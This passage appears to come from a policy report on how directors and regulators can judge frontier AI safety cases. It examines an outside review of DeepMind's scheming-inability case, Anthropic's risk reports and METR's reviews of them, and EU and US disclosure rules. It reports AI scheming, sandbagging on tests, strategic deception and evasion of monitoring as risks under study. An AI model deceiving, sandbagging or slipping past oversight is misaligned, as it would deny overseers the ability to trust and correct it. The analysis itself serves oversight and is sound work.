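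If severe harm requires both capabilities, the absence of either one prevents it. The argument therefore has two separate routes to its conclusion, and the second can act as a backup for the first.

| What turns out to be wrong | Stealth route | Awareness route | Does the conclusion still follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has top human-level stealth after all | Fails | Holds | Yes |
| Severe harm does not require that much stealth | Fails | Holds | Yes |
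| The model has basic situational awareness after all | Holds | Fails | Yes |
| Severe harm requires neither capability | Fails | Fails | No |
| The model deliberately did badly on all the tests | Fails | Fails | No |

In the second row, the first premise is false as written. Half of it is still true, but the conclusion now depends entirely on situational awareness, which a reader could easily overlook. The second premise stays true as long as the model lacks stealth, but the model does not need stealth in this case, so lacking it makes the model no safer.

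The backup is valuable only if the two routes fail for different reasons. Suppose each has an 80% chance of holding. If they are independent, the chance that at least one holds is 96% (1 − 0.2 × 0.2). If one cause would defeat both, that chance is still 80%. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on tests, is one such cause, and DeepMind itself listed it as a doubt about both sets of tests.

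The reviewers thought that either capability might be enough for severe harm, because a model's surroundings can partly make up for what it lacks. They wanted DeepMind to show that the model had neither. Under that standard, the whole case fails if the argument against either capability fails, just as Model M's case fails if any one sub-claim does.

### Four person-months of work

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by Stephen Barrett, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues, describes a review by six people who each spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in total. Between them, the reviewers knew about system safety, AI governance, machine learning and model testing, though some had never worked on a safety case.

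They used Assurance 2.0, whose approach to confidence is to check that an argument is sound before attaching any number to it. As a method of review, it went roughly like this:

1. Study the method, then read the safety case separately and write down doubts.
2. Establish what decision the case supports and what it covers, and check the form and logic of the argument.
3. Draw up an independent description of the system and of the ways it could cause severe harm.
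4. Search every part of the argument for defeaters, and judge how strongly the evidence supports each claim.
5. Write counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion.

The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, an approach Leveson recommends as a remedy for confirmation bias. They also advise others to form their own view of the risks before studying the developer's. Dallas gives nuclear inspectors similar advice.

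They never got as far as assessing confidence in the top claim, because too many defeaters remained. Two of them tried a formal method of weighing the test results. Using it made them look at the evidence from several angles, but they found its outputs of little direct use and published verbal ratings instead of numbers.

A first verdict may take less than four person-months. Barrett and colleagues spent much of their effort reconstructing information that DeepMind had not published. They say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early, on grounds they found almost at once, and asked for what was missing. A full review would probably take longer, because theirs covered only one round of criticism and the developer would normally respond and revise the case.

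The review's timing is a bigger problem than the labour it required. DeepMind expected its safety case to cover the model's immediate successors for four months. The review took three months and came out almost a year after the safety case, by which time Google had released Gemini 3 Pro. That was too late for a board to use the review in deciding on the model it concerned. The reviewers leave open whether the process could be faster, and suggest that reviewers might need to start earlier in a model's development.

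### What the first reading caught

The six reviewers found many of their final criticisms on first reading, at least when they pooled their notes, and they could already see that the case was incomplete. Those with more experience of AI, testing and safety assurance noticed more. All six were specialists who had just studied the review method, so a board could not expect to do as well on a first reading.

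The structured work that followed took six weeks. Barrett and colleagues do not publish the original list of doubts, so nobody outside the team can count how many findings were new. The likeliest additions are those that required checking something outside the argument itself:

- DeepMind cited two works to show that a model needs situational awareness to cause severe harm. One of them also discusses failures that do not require it, which DeepMind did not mention.
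- Nine of the eleven awareness tests are variations on one task. The reviewers count about three distinct tests in the set.
- The reviewers' own description of the system has eleven components, including tools, memory, monitors and the people who approve its work. DeepMind's tests examined one of them, the language model.

DeepMind had already published ten of the 20 defeaters on the final list. But it had said only that its case would hold in the near future despite these doubts. It did not estimate the risk from each one or explain why the risk was acceptable.

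Structured work can also lose significant points. When the team went back to its first notes, it found four that nobody had developed. One was that the tests measured what the model could do but not what it was inclined to do. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of companies' safety tests, had noted this the previous July. Another was that the case treated scheming ability as all or nothing, when a model might have some of it. A third was that a model doesn't need stealth where nobody is monitoring effectively.

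The fourth point may matter most to a board. DeepMind presented an inability argument, but its claim about stealth assumes that people are overseeing the model. If so, the conclusion depends partly on that oversight and may stop being true if the company relaxes it. A director who hears "the model is unable to cause severe harm" has no reason to suspect that approval depends on keeping the oversight in place.

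### An undefined harm in an undescribed setting

The safety case does not define "severe harm". In another paper, DeepMind described it as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. A company can reasonably say that it should not decide alone how much harm society will tolerate, but its safety case still needs a working definition, because without one nobody can say what would prove the case wrong. The reviewers used their own definition, a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

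The safety case is just as unclear about the setting. It covers "internal deployment", which could mean use by DeepMind's researchers or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain products with billions of users. It does not specify which teams would use the model, what tools the model would have or who could stop it. It also leaves unclear whether the claim applies to the language model alone or to the model together with its tools and memory.

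The reviewers also could not tell whether Google had relied on the case when it decided to release Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google cited the case in the model's published summary, but in its later safety framework it described its approach to misalignment as exploratory. When asked to guess what the case was for, the six reviewers suggested 14 possible purposes, from supporting a release decision to heading off regulation. The purpose affects how harshly to judge the other gaps, since a research paper about new tests can reasonably leave out details that a release decision needs.

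### The analogy with employees

The case for needing top human-level stealth rests on a claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind's diagram gives the evidence for this as "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers looked for both in the paper and found a short paragraph of assertion. They broke the analogy into three assumptions:

- Ordinary oversight has been enough to stop employees from causing severe harm.
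- The company will oversee AI systems at least as closely as it oversees people.
- AI systems resemble people in the ways that matter for oversight.

DeepMind itself listed doubts about the last two. It acknowledged that a company might oversee AI less strictly to save money, and that AI works faster than people and may have some superhuman skills.

Barrett and colleagues challenge the first assumption by citing ordinary failures that involved no stealth. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after it installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes.

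The CrowdStrike outage is a good counterexample to the claim as DeepMind worded it, but it is weaker evidence against the idea that a scheming model would need great stealth. Nobody intended the outage, so it shows that controls can let a harmful change through, but not how easily someone could cause one on purpose. Knight Capital lost less than $500 million, which is below the $1 billion threshold in the reviewers' own definition of severe harm. If severe harm means harm to humanity as a whole, CrowdStrike may not qualify either. Both the safety case and the objection are hard to assess because DeepMind does not define severe harm.

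The reviewers were more positive about the tests. They thought the results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show the skills being tested, but only weak support to the claim that it would lack them in real use. The model did about as well as people on two of the five stealth tests, which the reviewers counted as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim. They also criticised DeepMind for offering no proof that the model had not deliberately underperformed, known as sandbagging. Proof is a demanding standard, but DeepMind had not applied any technique to make sandbagging less likely either.

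### Questions that need no expertise

No board took part in the review, so the last column below is a judgement, made in hindsight, about what a careful director could have done.

| Gap | Plain question | Could a director have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Severe harm" undefined | How many deaths, or how much damage, would count? | Yes |
| No description of the system or its setting | Who will use this, with what tools, and who can stop it? | Yes |
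| Unclear role in the release decision | What are you asking us to approve on the strength of this? | Yes |
| Top claim broader than the argument | Does this cover accidents and deliberate misuse by people? | Yes |
| Premise resting on an analogy | Can we see the threat modelling and the examples? | Yes, by asking for the evidence that the diagram promises |
| Counterexamples from ordinary failures | Has an ordinary mistake ever done this much damage? | Probably, as the CrowdStrike outage was widely known |
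| Eleven tests that are mostly one test | How do the tests differ from each other? | Only with an open answer from the developer |
| Sources that do not show a consensus | Do these works support the claim? | No, somebody has to read them |
| Weak link between the tests and real use | Would a model that fails these tests also fail in practice? | A director could ask, but would need an expert to judge the answer |

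Directors can use the easy questions to find missing information without knowing whether an answer is technically correct. For example, they will notice if the presenter cannot say how much damage counts as severe. Answers about the quality of the evidence are harder to judge, because a fluent answer may sound convincing even if it is wrong.

A board could sensibly ask the easy questions before anyone pays for a full review. Barrett and colleagues noticed without any special tools that "severe harm" was undefined, but they needed specialists and time to establish that nine of the tests were variations on one task.

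### How far to trust the review

The reviewers thought the safety case's argument was clear and its tests thoughtful, and they commended DeepMind for releasing the tests publicly. They also found the safety case more open about its structure and some of its weaknesses than most public justifications for releasing frontier models. They attributed its gaps to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind in particular.

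The outside reviewers applied a very demanding standard. They judged the case as if it supported a release decision, although they could not establish that it did. They compared it with practice in fields such as aviation, where engineers may have to show that the chance of a catastrophic failure is around one in a billion, and argued that testing a model's behaviour can never be enough to show this. They may well be right, but every current frontier model would probably fail by that standard, so the verdict does little to help a board tell a better safety case from a worse one.

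Some of the criticism concerns departures from the rules of the CAE notation, such as missing side-claims. These departures have little bearing on safety unless they hide a gap in the reasoning, as a missing side-claim does for Model M.

The review cannot show that Assurance 2.0 works better than another method, because nobody used another method to review the same case. Bloomfield helped create Assurance 2.0 and design the review, and the team assessed the value of its own work. There is also no good way to estimate what the review missed. Two members checked the logic, but they started with different branches, so their lists of findings cannot be compared in the way that those of Greenwell and colleagues' two reviewers can. The DeepMind case's reviewers describe no step in which they reran DeepMind's tests. They tried to show only that the safety case had not ruled out Gemini 2.5 Pro causing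 harm, not that it would cause harm.

The reviewers also misdescribed the argument at least once. An appendix says that DeepMind requires both capabilities to be at top human level, but the case requires only a basic level of situational awareness, as the review's main text correctly states. If six specialists can confuse the two thresholds after three months, a director with one evening to read the case could easily do the same.

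### What the reviewers asked developers to provide

Most of the recommendations to developers would save a reviewer from having to guess. Barrett and colleagues want a safety case to include:

- the decision it supports, and whether it is a justification for release or a piece of research
- the exact version of the system, its tools, its users and the people who oversee it
- the design of the tests, the reasons for the pass marks and any precautions against sandbagging
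- the remaining defeaters, and the strongest and weakest parts of the argument
- the evidence that would overturn the conclusion, and the changes that would make the case invalid

The last item is especially important for AI. Developers want their models to plan better and understand their surroundings, because this makes them more useful. DeepMind was therefore working to improve some of the abilities whose absence was supposed to make Gemini safe. A safety case of this type needs an expiry date or a test result that would invalidate it.

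If a developer has to keep some evidence secret, the reviewers want the developer to say that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and show it to trusted outsiders where possible. They also recommend naming the organisation rather than individual employees as the author of a safety case, partly because people find it uncomfortable to give and receive criticism.

### DeepMind's response and later practice

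DeepMind had only brief contact with the team. Before the project began, Phuong explained what the top claim was meant to cover. The reviewers understood that it was deliberately broad, on the assumption that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. DeepMind could also comment on a draft near the end of the project, but the published review does not report any comments.

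Google's later documents answer some of the reviewers' questions. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) calls the argument about stealth and situational awareness exploratory and gives no explicit criteria for accepting risk under it. Gemini 3 Pro solved one of four stealth tests and three of eleven awareness tests. Google had tested a similar earlier version, but stated that further evaluations had found no material change in capability since then. The case for Model M omits this side-claim.

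The same report shows that an exploratory argument can still influence a safety judgement. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in limited circumstances. Google replied that this was very unlikely to cause severe harm, because the model was not good enough at stealth and situational awareness. A board that read only this reply would not learn how much Google's conclusion depended on the analogy with employees or on a set of very similar tests.

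Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives stealth and situational awareness a more formal role. It sets critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards might pose a heightened risk of severe harm, and lower "tracked" levels for lesser but still significant risks. The two capabilities now share a tracked level. When a model reaches it, Google will periodically assess the model's alignment, its capabilities and the company's defences, including for high-risk internal use. The framework came out ten days before the date on the review, so it cannot be a response to the published version.

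The framework treats a model that reaches none of the critical levels as acceptable, because it should lack the capabilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm. This is an inability argument, but the framework requires a safety case only for models that reach a critical level. A board could therefore rely on a finding of inability even though nobody was required to write out the argument for it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) sets out some of this reasoning anyway, with separate sections on the scope of its loss-of-control risk assessment, the key assumptions of that assessment, and the model's alignment.

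## Anthropic's risk reports and their outside reviews

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes its safety arguments in risk reports, which assess what its models could do wrong and the measures against it. It does this even for models that it does not think have reached its highest danger thresholds. The first report was a trial, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described as practice for obligations the company might take on later. They judged that there was a very low but "not fully negligible" risk that the models of summer 2025 would act on their own in ways that led to a later catastrophe.

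The reports soon became longer. Anthropic's February 2026 report on a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, was 53 pages long, according to SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* (2026). Anthropic (2026) wrote on its policy page that ruling out a model's ability to automate AI research was becoming harder and took judgements "more subjective than we would like". A broader report of about 100 pages followed the same month, and the next one, in August, had 186. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz went through the August report almost claim by claim, found it hard to finish and apologised for any errors of interpretation. He reads such documents regularly, so a director who doesn't would probably find it harder.

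The part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on misalignment is built much like a safety case, with eight main claims. In simplified form:

- The models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly.
- The misalignment that Anthropic knows about will probably do little harm.
- Severe misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely if it would show up widely, and will probably do little harm if it appears only in particular contexts.
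- Safeguards would probably limit the damage from most of this.
- Anthropic has considered enough kinds of threat, and the risk that somebody deliberately makes a model misaligned is low.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic accepts that if the first claim is false, many of the others fail too. A reader who counts eight claims could easily overestimate the conclusion's independent support.

Anthropic rated three risks in both of the broader reports:

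| Risk of catastrophe from | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned models in high-stakes settings | Very low | Low |
| Automated research and development (R&D) | Very low | Low, with less confidence |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Very low, corrected in August to low | Low |

### Who decides and who hears afterwards

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary policy on catastrophic risk, sets out what happens to a report before publication. In the version that took effect on 8 July, the steps are:

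1. Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Colleagues criticise the draft, and trusted outsiders usually do too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the member of staff in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead.
4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

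The Trust is an independent body that works to hold Anthropic to its mission. Anthropic announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, an economist who led the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, as a member of the Trust. He has a great deal of experience making decisions based on expert advice, but in a field other than AI.

Directors and trustees therefore usually learn of a decision after two executives have made it. The exception is that the board and the Trust must both approve the report when the decision depends largely on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little danger because competitors' models are dangerous anyway. It makes sense to involve them then, since whether a company may impose a large risk because others do is not a technical question. But the Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, and so presumably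 also judges whether a decision depends on this argument enough to require their approval.

Reports have become more important as Anthropic has removed fixed rules from its policy. Until October 2024 it used tests specified in advance. It then switched to arguments that a model is far enough from a threshold, because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Directors therefore have to judge an argument instead of comparing a test result with a pass mark. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions of the policy also committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic dropped that unconditional commitment in February 2026, arguing that a pause by one careful company might leave less careful ones to set the pace.

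There appears to be no public account of a meeting at which Anthropic's board or Trust questioned a risk report, asked for more evidence or changed a decision because of one. The Trust has had the power to demand an outside review since April 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, it had not used that power for the August report when the report came out. The Trust writes a closing commentary in Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), but that document assesses the company's progress towards its whole charter. The directors may well ask searching questions in private, but outsiders have no way to find out.

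Two other developers' policies from 2025 also left the first decision to management. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a group of internal safety leaders makes recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 allowed general release of a model that had reached a critical capability level only after an appropriate corporate governance body had found the safety case adequate. A board can normally overrule a chief executive whatever such a policy contains, so its oversight depends in practice on whether anything prompts the directors to review the decision.

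### What METR accepted and what it found weak

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates frontier AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's reports since the first one. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts and other materials. METR agreed with the company's assessment of the risk. It also had unredacted access to the report on Opus 4.6 and reviewed two versions of it. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence generally clear but thought more analysis would improve the report in places.

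METR was much less satisfied with the part of the broader February report on automated R&D, the use of AI to do research that people do now. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from this was very low. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." That sentence comes from an updated review, which already took account of changes Anthropic was expected to make. METR (2026) published it alongside the original review, which assessed the document Anthropic first sent.

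The risk may still have been very low, and better evidence for that may have existed outside the report. But even if the risk was low, a reader who believed the conclusion based on the report alone would have been right partly by luck.

METR reviewed two sections of the August report separately. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their review "relatively lightweight". They had only the internal version of the report, so they could judge its reasoning but not check its evidence. The second review, of the section on automated R&D, drew on a private version of the report and extensive non-public data.

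The reviews of the August report came out 67 and 83 days after it. When the second came out, on 5 November, the models covered in the report had been in use for at least 113 days. Anthropic's policy is to ask outside reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a report. The company hopes eventually to have the review finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, and may later require this.

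### Agreement on the verdict but not on the threshold

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. Anthropic thought those models had not crossed its early warning threshold, but METR thought it plausible that they already had.

Anthropic considers the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research doubles the pace of AI progress. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and methods three times as efficient, so models improve by a factor of 9. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, which improves models by a factor of 81 (9 × 9) rather than 18. In August Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly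 faster but not yet twice as fast.

The definition had also changed on 8 July, a week before the cutoff date for the August report's coverage of Anthropic's models. Anthropic clarified that the threshold is not crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. The company wants to detect when progress becomes self-reinforcing, and steady progress is some evidence that it has not. Mowshowitz is less charitable about such changes in general, and expects AI companies to adjust a threshold, or find some other way around it, whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless.

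A director who heard only that METR agreed the risk was low would miss several consequences of this disagreement:

- Unless the Trust asks for an outside review, Anthropic has to obtain one only if it concludes that a model has crossed this threshold and the public report leaves out important information. METR's opinion does not trigger the requirement, although Anthropic arranged reviews anyway.
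- Anthropic plans to have stronger protections by the time its models cross the threshold, including complete logs of its critical AI development work.
- If Anthropic has such a model and a clear lead over its competitors, it has promised to delay development until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained.

The case for Model M shows why the reasons for a verdict matter even when everyone agrees on it. Suppose two reviewers both recommend release. One thinks the model cannot help an attacker. The other thinks it can, but expects the company to notice and stop misuse on its website. If the company later lets customers download the model, only the first reviewer's recommendation still holds. A board that recorded only "both reviewers approve" would not know that it had to consult the reviewers again.

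### What "low" means

Mowshowitz could find no strict definition that separates Anthropic's risk ratings of "very low", "low" and "medium". He would have been inclined to rate the risk from misalignment as medium, but without a definition, nobody can tell whether he and Anthropic disagree about the size of the risk or about what the ratings mean.

Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" after incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. It said that it made the change because it was less certain, and that its arguments "likely still support" the old rating. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) also quotes Anthropic as being less confident about its strongest internal model than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Readers may take the new rating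 as evidence of greater danger, though Anthropic had partly lost the ability to measure that danger.

Mowshowitz found a possible contradiction in the risk ratings. One of the eight claims rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, while the overall risk is rated very low. These ratings conflict if the overall rating includes deliberate misalignment and "low" means the same in both places. Anthropic leaves deliberate misalignment out of most of the analysis, so it may have meant to leave it out of the overall rating too. A director with no technical knowledge could have noticed the discrepancy and asked about it.

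The section on biological weapons does contain numbers, which Mowshowitz reports. For each group that might try to develop a weapon more dangerous than any before it, Anthropic estimates a 1–10% chance of an attempt, a 1–10% chance that an attempt succeeds and a 5–20% chance per decade that somebody then uses the weapon or it escapes. Multiplying the low figures gives 1 in 200,000 per decade, and multiplying the high ones gives 1 in 500. The overall range, 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50, is ten times as high at both ends, so the calculation seems to assume ten such groups.

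Anyone with a calculator can work this out and ask why there are ten, but the calculation doesn't show whether a 10% chance of an attempt is too high or too low. Mowshowitz thinks several of the estimates are too low, especially the chance of accidental release. The range also appears to describe the total likelihood of such a catastrophe, so a reader still has to judge how much of that risk Claude adds.

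Ratings also don't show disagreement among the people who set them. Anthropic gave one of its own models access to internal messages and documents and asked it to review a draft of the misalignment section. The model wrote that the decision to raise the rating had been "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. It called the section candid and largely faithful, but one part "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had redacted a revealing incident in full. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them with the report. The board and the Trust receive internal criticism, so they should have known about any such dispute, but the public learned of it only because Anthropic published the review.

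### One passage, checked line by line

The August report's passage on a safeguard failure shows how much a careful non-specialist can understand. Anthropic pays people at outside firms to talk to its models and rate the answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons did not run on these conversations. Anthropic later searched the records and concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased the danger to the public. The figures below come from The Next Web's account.

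| Anthropic's statement | What a non-specialist can check | What has to be taken on trust, and from whom |
|---|---|---|
| About 50,000 people had 133 million exchanges | The average is about 2,660 exchanges each, which is plausible for paid work | The totals, from Anthropic's engineers |
| A Claude model searched every message people sent and flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk | The two totals count different things, so dividing them gives no meaningful rate | That the search missed little, from Anthropic, which also built the model |
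| 757 of these came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest from deliberate safety testing | This leaves 378 from safety testing | That the records show correctly who was testing, from Anthropic and the outside firms |
| Staff read the 62, and 30 of those from safety testing | On these figures, people read 92 of the 1,197, or 8% | The readers' knowledge of biology, from Anthropic |
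| Staff found no clearly concerning misuse | They did find a handful of conversations with possible harmful uses, so "none" would be too strong | Where the readers drew the line, from Anthropic |

Almost everything in the last column depends on Anthropic. The second row matters most, because the rest of the search is useless if the model missed the dangerous conversations. A director who knows no biology could ask whether anyone had tested the model by hiding known examples among the records, and how many it found.

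Anthropic now acknowledges that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", meaning a place where harm could happen. Readers could not have found this omission in February, however carefully they read the report. The Nimrod safety case similarly left out the route the fuel could take. Anthropic rightly concluded that other gaps of this kind are more likely than it had thought. It also publicly corrected its February rating, which few organisations that write safety cases do.

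### Relying on experts instead

Since most readers cannot check such statements, Anthropic wants independent experts to do it for them. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. It has begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its conclusions. This helps both the public, who lack access to the evidence, and directors, who can see far more of it but may lack the expertise to judge it.

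The value of this substitute depends on what the experts saw, whether they can judge it and whether they are free to report what they think. Anthropic's policy covers the last two fairly well. Reviewers need experience of testing for dangerous capabilities and of the ways such tests mislead. They must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, individual reviewers must not have close personal relationships with anyone there, and their organisation should not depend entirely on companies like Anthropic for its success. However, Anthropic still chooses the reviewers, subject to the Trust's approval, and admits that there are no well-established organisations or procedures for this work.

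The two reviews of the August report also show that giving reviewers better access can leave the public with less to check. Jurkovic and colleagues saw only the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing. In response to its comments, they changed only minor wording and a point of method. METR's other team saw far more, but it disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published alongside its review, that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. The second team's conclusions are probably better supported, but an outsider has to accept them largely on METR's word.

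METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's own findings depended on them. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are. METR reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it. Publishing everything might therefore not have settled whether the models had crossed the threshold.

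METR wrote all of these reviews, so any blind spot it has is likely to recur in them, even though different people sign them. The two reviewers of the air traffic cases found mostly different faults, which suggests that a second organisation reading the same section would find further faults. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. But its policy lets it give each reviewer a different section, as long as every part has an outside reader, and in that case the board would still have only one outside opinion on each claim.

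## Laws and proposals that put AI safety arguments before governments

Anthropic wrote the policy behind its risk reports and can change it. Governments have begun to set their own rules about what developers must disclose, but none of the main laws requires a full safety case. Researchers had proposed a more demanding process, in which a reviewer would examine a safety case and a board or regulator would then decide whether the company could go ahead.

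### A writer, a reviewer and a decision-maker

Buhl and colleagues wanted both companies and governments to use safety cases. A company's senior managers would use them to decide whether to train or release a model. A regulator could start by collecting safety cases to learn how companies manage risk, and seek enforcement powers later if the danger grew. It could also require companies to get a safety case approved before releasing a model, as nuclear regulators do for plants, or use the case after an accident to judge whether the company had been negligent.

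The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests frontier models, later described a similar process in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* The writer of a safety case sends it to a red team, which looks for flaws. If the red team approves the case, it goes to a decision-maker, who can still send it back with comments. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, who wrote the paper, think safety cases are currently most useful for companies' own decisions. They admit that nobody yet knows how to write a full and correct one for a frontier model, or even how to word its top claim.

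Both versions assume at several points that the reader will understand the case:

- Buhl and colleagues expect a safety case to help decision-makers who do not know the system well, because it explains how each piece of evidence bears on safety. They cite no test of whether it does.
- The institute's decision-maker can reject a case that the red team has approved. To do so for a good reason, that person has to notice something the red team missed or have a different view of how much risk is acceptable.
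- Somebody has to notice when an approval no longer applies. The case that Buhl and colleagues sketch allows for about a year of improvements in how people use the model and for some further training, after which the developer has to write a new one.
- The institute imagines a company's staff consulting the safety case after somebody publishes a way around a model's safeguards. They would have to find and understand the relevant part quickly, perhaps without having worked on it.

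Buhl and colleagues say a reviewer should ideally have expertise in AI and risk, time to read in depth, the power to demand information, and access to the model. They set no comparable requirements for the board or official who decides. They also point out that a company may have to give up some independence to get a more knowledgeable reviewer, because an outside ethics board will probably know less about the model than the company's own safety team.

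They warn decision-makers not to rely too heavily on safety cases until reviewers have enough capacity. But they also want developers to promise not to release future generations of models until a safety case has passed internal review. These recommendations are compatible if passing review is necessary for release but not sufficient. A busy board could easily forget this and treat the reviewer's approval as the decision to release.

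### Safety cases compared with fixed rules

The main alternative to safety cases is for a government to specify which tests and safeguards a company must use. Buhl and colleagues think such rules are easier for outsiders to scrutinise and for officials to enforce consistently. Safety cases are more flexible, but an official has to judge each one and may sometimes accept a poor one. The public may also be unable to tell whether the regulator is doing its job, since much of a safety case may be secret.

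They still favour safety cases for frontier AI, mainly because the technology changes quickly and only a few well-funded companies develop it. They also rely on the usual argument that companies know their own systems best. That is a good reason to let companies choose their methods, but also a reason to doubt that a regulator can judge the choice. A government needs expertise to write good rules, but under a safety case regime it needs that expertise every time a company submits a case.

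Buhl and colleagues suggest using safety cases for the most advanced models and turning the best practices into fixed rules for later models of similar ability. That would leave regulators more time to assess unfamiliar arguments.

### What governments receive now

| Law or framework | What the developer provides | Timing | Can officials stop a release? | Is a structured argument required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
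| EU code of practice | A model report to the European Commission's AI Office | By the day the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | Yes, but the company does not need their approval first | A detailed justification, with no set structure |
| California's SB 53 | A public safety framework, and incident reports to the state | Incidents within 15 days | No | No |
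| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A public safety framework, and incident reports to the state | Incidents within 72 hours | No | No |
| Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Much the same, with an independent audit | An audit every year from 2028 | No | No |
| US voluntary testing framework | Access to the model for the federal government | Up to 30 days before release | Not under the framework, but the government has used export controls | None made public |

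Most of these deadlines apply to companies. Only the federal framework gives officials time to examine a model before its release, and the 30 days it allows is short. The outside reviews of DeepMind's safety case and Anthropic's August report all took more than two months to appear.

### The European model report

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms from such models. Developers can follow a code of practice or show that they comply in some other way (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires a report on each model, but one report may cover several closely connected models.

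The report must contain a "detailed justification" of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins. The company must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, and explain how it decided to go ahead. This is close to a safety case, but the part of the code on model reports does not use that term or specify how to connect the justification to the evidence. A company could therefore meet the requirement without making a clear argument.

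Some of the other requirements would help a sceptical reader. The company must describe the versions of the model and their expected uses, state the limitations of its safeguards, and provide at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If no independent outsider took part in the tests, it must explain why. DeepMind's reviewers lacked much of this information.

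The company has to update the report if it has reason to think the justification has been seriously undermined. The code gives further training as an example of what could do this. If Model M's developer had submitted a report in February and then trained the model in programming for a month, it might have had to update the report before releasing the new version. But the developer would first have to recognise that the training mattered, and the person who wrote the case for Model M did not. For its most capable models, a company generally has to send an update at least every six months in any case.

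The AI Office receives the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them, so officials get more evidence than the public does. But if the office believes a company is acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version without delay. The interim version must include the justification but can omit the test results, so officials could have the argument without most of its evidence for about three weeks after a release.

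### What the AI Office can do with a report

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). These are strong powers, but the AI Office has to decide to intervene, often against a product that people already use, whereas a nuclear inspector can withhold permission until the company has made its case. The AI Office may therefore need to be more confident in its objections than a nuclear inspector would.

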